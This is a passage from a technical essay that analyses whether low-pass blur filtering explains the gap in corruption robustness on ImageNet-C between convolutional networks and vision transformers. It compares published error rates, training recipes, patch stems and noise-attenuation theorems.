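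| ResNet-50 (Vasconcelos and colleagues), 90 epochs | 76.5 | 71.4 |
| The same, blurred | 77.5 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 (Vasconcelos and colleagues), 180 epochs with RandAugment | 77.2 | 67.4 |
| The same, blurred | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 58.0 to 62.0 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 54.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 53.2 |

For Zhang's network and DeiT-S, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{76.4 - 73.4}{76.4 - 54.6} = \frac{3.0}{21.8} \approx 14\%$$

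The same calculation gives 8% for the 90-epoch network of Vasconcelos and colleagues and 15% for the one with RandAugment.

Blurred networks close a larger share of the gap to Swin-T than to DeiT-S because Swin-T is less robust. The RandAugment network closes 35% of the gap if Swin-T's mCE is 62.0, and 20% if it is 58.0. Both mCE values are published, and they differ by more than any gain from blur in the table. Still, no blurred network here reaches even the worst published score for Swin-T.

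### Shares by corruption family

If blur and attention protect a network in the same way, blur should close much more of the gap on noise than on other corruptions. Checking this requires separate scores for noise. DeiT-S has an average CE of 46.8 on the three noise types, according to *CycleMLP*, so its other twelve CEs must average 56.6 to give an mCE of 54.6.

Zhang reports raw errors, but Vasconcelos and colleagues list the CEs of the same blurred network. Dividing the raw errors by these CEs gives AlexNet's error, about 90% on noise. Blur lowered the raw noise error by 4.4 points, so it lowered the average noise CE by about 4.9 points, from 79.2 to 74.3.

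| Blurred ResNet-50 | Share closed, all types | Noise | Other twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, 90 epochs | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, RandAugment | 15% | 0% | 18% |

Blur closes about the same share of the gap on every type of corruption in Zhang's network, and a smaller share on noise than on other corruptions in the other two. I would not read much into the difference between 4% and 10%, because each figure comes from one training run per network. But the low-pass account predicts that blur helps most on noise, and none of the three rows shows this.

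On noise corruptions, DeiT-S has a CE about 32 points lower than Zhang's unblurred network, but this contributes only 6.5 points, or 30%, of the 21.8-point difference in mCE.

For the four blur corruptions (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) reports errors on 5,000 images relative to ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet, so ResNet-50 scores 100. The averages are 75 for ViT-S, 81 for ConvNeXt-T and 90 for Swin-T. By Zhang's raw errors, the blurred ResNet-50 scores about 98 relative to the unblurred version, so adding blur filters closes about 8% of the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-S. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different ResNet-50 weights.

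Error also varies widely among the transformers in that benchmark. ViT-B scores 49, Swin-B 78, and the much smaller ViT-T 108, so softmax attention again does not guarantee a lower error than ResNet-50's.

### Mismatches between the sources

Several differences between the blurred ResNets and DeiT-S could move the calculated share in either direction:

- **Training recipe.** Vasconcelos and colleagues trained for 90 epochs without strong augmentation or for 180 with RandAugment. The DeiT recipe runs for 300 epochs with heavier augmentation. This is the most serious mismatch, and it probably makes the gap too large.
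- **Clean accuracy.** DeiT-S is 1.4 to 2.8 points more accurate than the blurred ResNets on clean images, so some of its lead on corrupted images reflects better classification in general.
- **Scoring.** All the mCEs use AlexNet's errors as the divisor, but the range of scores for Swin-T suggests an uncertainty of a few points.
- **Size.** ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image and DeiT-S needs 4.6 billion. This difference is too small to matter much.

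Pretraining and resolution do match. Neither family had extra training images, and all these networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels.

### Training both families with the same recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, measured how much of the gap comes from the training recipe. (They are a different group from the Bai and colleagues who proposed HAT.) They first trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 epochs each, reaching clean accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. They then brought the ResNet's recipe closer to the transformer's, one component at a time.

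Their ImageNet-C scores must be converted before we can compare them with the earlier ones. They call the measure mCE, but their DeiT-S trained for 300 epochs scores 42.8, not 54.6. A later paper on the same scale gives 48.4 for Swin-T and 41.6 for ConvNeXt-T, while the ConvNeXt paper gives 62.0 and 53.2. All three ratios are 0.78, close to the ratio of raw error to mCE in Zhang's data. The scores therefore appear to be raw errors, averaged over corruption types and severities without dividing by AlexNet's errors. By this ratio, blur's 1.9-point improvement in mCE with RandAugment equals about 1.5 points of raw error.

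The last column of the next table shows what share of each gap a 1.5-point gain would close. The gain is hypothetical, since nobody blurred these networks.

| Comparison with DeiT-S | CNN error (%) | DeiT-S error (%) | Gap | Share closed by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, each network's usual recipe, 100 epochs | 57.9 | 48.0 | 9.9 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe, 100 epochs | 55.6 | 48.0 | 7.6 | 20% |
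| ResNet-50, best recipe found, 100 epochs | 52.3 | 48.0 | 4.3 | 35% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | 50.3 | 42.8 | 7.5 | 20% |
| ResNet-101, DeiT recipe, 300 epochs | 45.8 | 42.8 | 3.0 | 50% |

The best training recipe for ResNet-50 kept its usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, because AdamW raised the error by 2.4 points. Lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve reduced the error by 1.0 point, and adding RandAugment and mixup reduced it by another 4.6. Together these changes closed 57% of the original gap, about four times as much as blur does by the same measure.

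The remaining 4.3-point gap probably underestimates what the architecture contributes at 100 epochs, because Bai and colleagues chose the best ResNet-50 recipe using the robustness benchmarks themselves and made no such search for DeiT-S. However, the best ResNet-50 was 1.1 points less accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, which puts it at a disadvantage.

ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S and roughly the same clean accuracy (80.2% against 79.9%), but its error on corrupted images is 3.0 points higher. The gap between ResNet-200 and DeiT-B is similar, at 2.8 points. So a difference remains after matching both training recipe and clean accuracy, but it is much smaller than the 22 points of mCE in the usual comparison.

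Bai and colleagues also tried to transfer the robustness through distillation. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S had an error of 54.2%, only 1.4 points better than without a teacher, while a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 reached 49.3%, close to its usual 48.0%. They concluded that the robustness comes from the architecture, specifically its "self-attention-like" design. The experiments support the claim about the architecture but don't isolate attention, because DeiT-S also differs from ResNet-50 in its patch embedding, grid, normalisation layers and activation functions.

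*Transformed CNNs* (2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of attention by converting convolutions in pretrained ResNets into self-attention layers and continuing training. A converted ResNet-101 matched or beat an unconverted ResNet-200 on ImageNet-C and two other robustness benchmarks, although its clean accuracy was lower. This is some evidence that attention adds robustness within an otherwise convolutional network. But part of the gain may come from the additional training, and the result doesn't show whether attention helped by filtering.

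### Convolutional networks that match DeiT-S without blur

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, reached the opposite conclusion from the earlier paper, which two of them co-wrote. They trained nearly all their networks with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. Their ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 51.2%, 8.4 points higher than DeiT-S at 42.8%.

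They then borrowed three features of transformers other than attention. They replaced ResNet's initial layers, called the stem, with a ViT-style patch embedding, enlarged the convolution kernels from 3 × 3 to as much as 11 × 11, and removed most of the activation and normalisation layers. They tested these changes on four ResNet variants built from depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and so reduce the computation that large kernels need. In an inverted block, the middle layers have more channels than the input and output.

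| Block type | Ordinary stem | 16 × 16 patch stem | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise | 50.1 | 44.3 | 42.3 |
| Inverted | 47.7 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, depthwise layer first | 47.9 | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, depthwise layer last | 49.0 | 43.8 | 41.6 |

With all three changes, every variant had a lower error than DeiT-S. Across three random seeds, average errors ranged from 41.2% to 41.9%, with standard deviations of up to 0.6. The lead over DeiT-S is small, but these networks close the 8.4-point gap without attention or a fixed blur.

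The patch stem alone closed at least 78% of the gap in corruption error between each variant and DeiT-S, and all of it in the inverted variant. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points, so better classification of clean images can't explain the improvement.

A large patch embedding could act as a low-pass filter on the image, as the earlier calculation for an averaging embedding showed. Two controls fit this idea. A stem with 4 × 4 patches gave no consistent benefit. A stack of four 3 × 3 convolutions shrinks the image as much as the 16 × 16 patches do but helped much less (48.4 against 44.3 in the depthwise variant), so the coarser grid alone does not explain the gain.

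Noise removal doesn't seem to explain some other results from the same networks. The patch stem raised the depthwise variant's accuracy from 10.6% to 17.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have misleading textures, and from 41.3% to 44.8% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

Neither set of images contains added pixel noise, so the patch stem may also change which features the network learns. Wang and colleagues report only averages over the corruption types, so it is unclear how much of the gain on ImageNet-C came from noise. In either case, a filter at the input operates before attention, so it is not the mechanism described in the low-pass account.

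ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention, also matches DeiT-S in corruption error. Among larger networks, ConvNeXt-B (46.8) is about level with ViT-B (46.4). *A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports errors of 43.1 for ConvNeXt-B and 38.8 for ConvNeXt-XL with pretraining on a larger dataset and images of 384 × 384 pixels.

### Matched recipes or best recipes

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to training both families with the same recipe, because a recipe that suits one can harm the other. They compared public versions of BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, each trained in its usual way and mostly pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and found "no clear winner". They did not test on ImageNet-C, so they provide no mCE for the calculation here.

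Pinto and colleagues' tests bear on the idea that transformers are robust because they rely less on texture. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, ViT-L/16 chose the shape most often, scoring 47.2%. But ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and ConvNeXt-B (30.6%) scored almost the same, and Swin-B scored lower, at 27.0%. They conclude that attention alone doesn't prevent a bias towards texture.

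Using the same training recipe for both networks is better for finding causes, since it removes one explanation for a difference. Comparing each network at its best shows whether CNNs can match a transformer's robustness, and the ConvNeXt results suggest that they can.

ConvNeXt also tends to perform like the transformers in newer benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found that a pretrained ConvNeXt-L matched the best transformer, ViT-L, at 57.4% on the study's measure of natural robustness. *Family Matters* (2025) studied networks that keep adapting to the corrupted images of ImageNet-C during testing. When the adaptation method masked patches of the image, ViTs and ConvNeXts had much lower errors than older CNNs.

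The grouping did not hold when the method masked low frequencies instead. The errors of ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L rose to nearly chance level from defocus blur onwards, while ViT-L/16 remained stable and ViT-B/16 was in the middle with the older CNNs. Two networks with equal corruption error therefore don't necessarily use image frequencies in the same way. Because the networks changed during testing, these errors are not comparable with an ordinary mCE.

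### What a small gap does to the test

The share of the gap closed becomes unstable as the gap shrinks. The same 1.5-point gain from blurring closes 15% of the 9.9-point gap but 50% of the 3.0-point gap. Against the redesigned networks of Wang and colleagues, the gap is negative, so the share has no useful meaning.

Random variation is also a problem. ResNet-50 trained with a 300-epoch DeiT recipe had an error of 50.3% in Bai and colleagues' study and 51.2% in Wang and colleagues', a difference of 0.9 points. Blur improved the error of Vasconcelos and colleagues' 90-epoch network by about 1.1 points. Measuring how much of a 3-point gap blur explains would therefore take several training runs of each network.

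The blur experiment tests whether low-pass filtering is enough to give a CNN the robustness of a transformer. If a patch stem, larger kernels or better augmentation can close the gap without blur, success with blur would not single out filtering as the cause. Saikia and colleagues' ResNet-50 already scored 53.6 with strong augmentation and no smoothness penalty, slightly better than DeiT-S, though DeiT-S did not have the same augmentation.

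This doesn't refute the low-pass account for transformers. A CNN and a transformer could reach the same error for different reasons, and the transformer's robustness might still come from attention.

### Gaussian noise in 1,174 pretrained models

Kim and colleagues, whose pooling experiments were described earlier, looked for the design choices that protect networks against Gaussian noise. They measured the ImageNet accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library of vision models, with and without noise. They then ranked the models on both measures and recorded how many places each moved, counting a model as robust if it ranked higher with noise than without.

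Rises in rank were associated with larger stem kernels (such as larger patches in a ViT), lower input resolution, average pooling instead of max-pooling, and ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP's. A ViT-B with 32 × 32 patches rose the most, by 506 places.

That number exaggerates the benefit of large patches. The ViT-B with 32 × 32 patches fell from 74.9% to 58.4% under noise, and the matching model with 16 × 16 patches fell from 79.2% to 62.2%. Both lost about 17 points, and the model with smaller patches remained more accurate. Among versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K, larger patches actually went with larger losses:

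| Patch size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) | Loss | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 12.3 | 27 places up |
| 16 × 16 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 | 65 places up |
| 32 × 32 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 15.4 | 327 places up |

A weaker model starts lower in the ranking and has more places to gain, so the rankings are poor evidence that large patches protect a ViT. Better evidence comes from the controlled experiments of Wang and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues' own ResNets.

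Resolution has a clearer effect. A ViT-B/16 with 384 × 384 pixel images was more accurate on clean images than the 224 × 224 version (81.1% against 79.2%) but less accurate under noise (60.2% against 62.2%). The larger images produce 576 patches instead of 196, so attention has more tokens over which to average out noise. If that averaging were the main protection, we would expect the high-resolution model to lose less accuracy under noise. However, some models did slightly better under noise at the higher resolution.

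#### The theory of noise attenuation

Kim and colleagues support the correlations with theorems. The first, already mentioned, is that the fraction of independent noise energy surviving a low-pass stem kernel $K_k$ of size $k \times k$ falls with the square of its size:

$$\gamma(k) = \lVert K_k \rVert_F^2 \le \frac{C}{k^2}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $k$. A second theorem gives the same rule for shrinking an image after filtering it: going from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy per pixel.

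The theorems assume a low-pass kernel, meaning one whose response falls with frequency at least as fast as a certain curve. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on box and Gaussian kernels, which are low-pass by construction, so their check does not show that trained patch embeddings satisfy it. The theorems also cover only the noise, so they do not establish whether a large kernel removes useful detail as fast as it removes noise.

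The explanation for CLIP has a similar weakness. Image preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. CLIP models divide by about 0.27 and many supervised ViTs by 0.5, which makes the bound on how far noise can move the output 1.91 times larger for CLIP. But the division scales the image and the noise equally, so the noise is no stronger relative to the image.

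The constants matter in practice. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP model on the Pets dataset with the supervised constants, accuracy under noise rose from 76.3% to 87.2%, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. This large gain in noise robustness came without filtering or any change to attention.

#### Blurred ResNets in the same study

Two of the controlled experiments bear directly on blur in CNNs. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-D have the same stem, but D downsamples with average pooling, while C skips positions. Under Gaussian noise, D was more accurate on all five datasets, by margins ranging from 1.3 points on Caltech-101 to 12.7 on Cars. The difference on Pets was much smaller than the variation between training runs.

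The other experiment asked whether averaging is useful throughout the network or only near the input. ResNet-AA uses average pooling in every downsampling layer. Kim and colleagues describe it as marginally more robust than a ResNet with average pooling only in the stem, but their test accuracies under noise are mixed:

| Dataset | Average pooling in the stem only | ResNet-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 49.3 | 49.6 |
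| Caltech-101 | 60.8 | 60.1 |
| Aircraft | 43.1 | 42.3 |
| Birds | 26.8 | 27.5 |
| Cars | 51.2 | 50.3 |

The additional averaging helped on two datasets and hurt on three, always by less than a point. Nearly all the protection came from the first pooling layer, as Kim and colleagues conclude. This agrees with Saikia and colleagues, whose smoothness penalty worked best on the first convolution.

Kim and colleagues say that their theory turns the observed correlations into causal mechanisms. The controlled ResNet experiments support a causal effect of average pooling, at least on small datasets. The evidence is weaker for the ViTs, because public models that differ in patch size or resolution can also differ in how long and how well they were trained, and the theorems describe idealised layers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruption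 types in ImageNet-C. It contributes 5.3 points to ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, so a ResNet-50 that made no errors on Gaussian noise but was otherwise unchanged would still be about 17 points behind DeiT-S.
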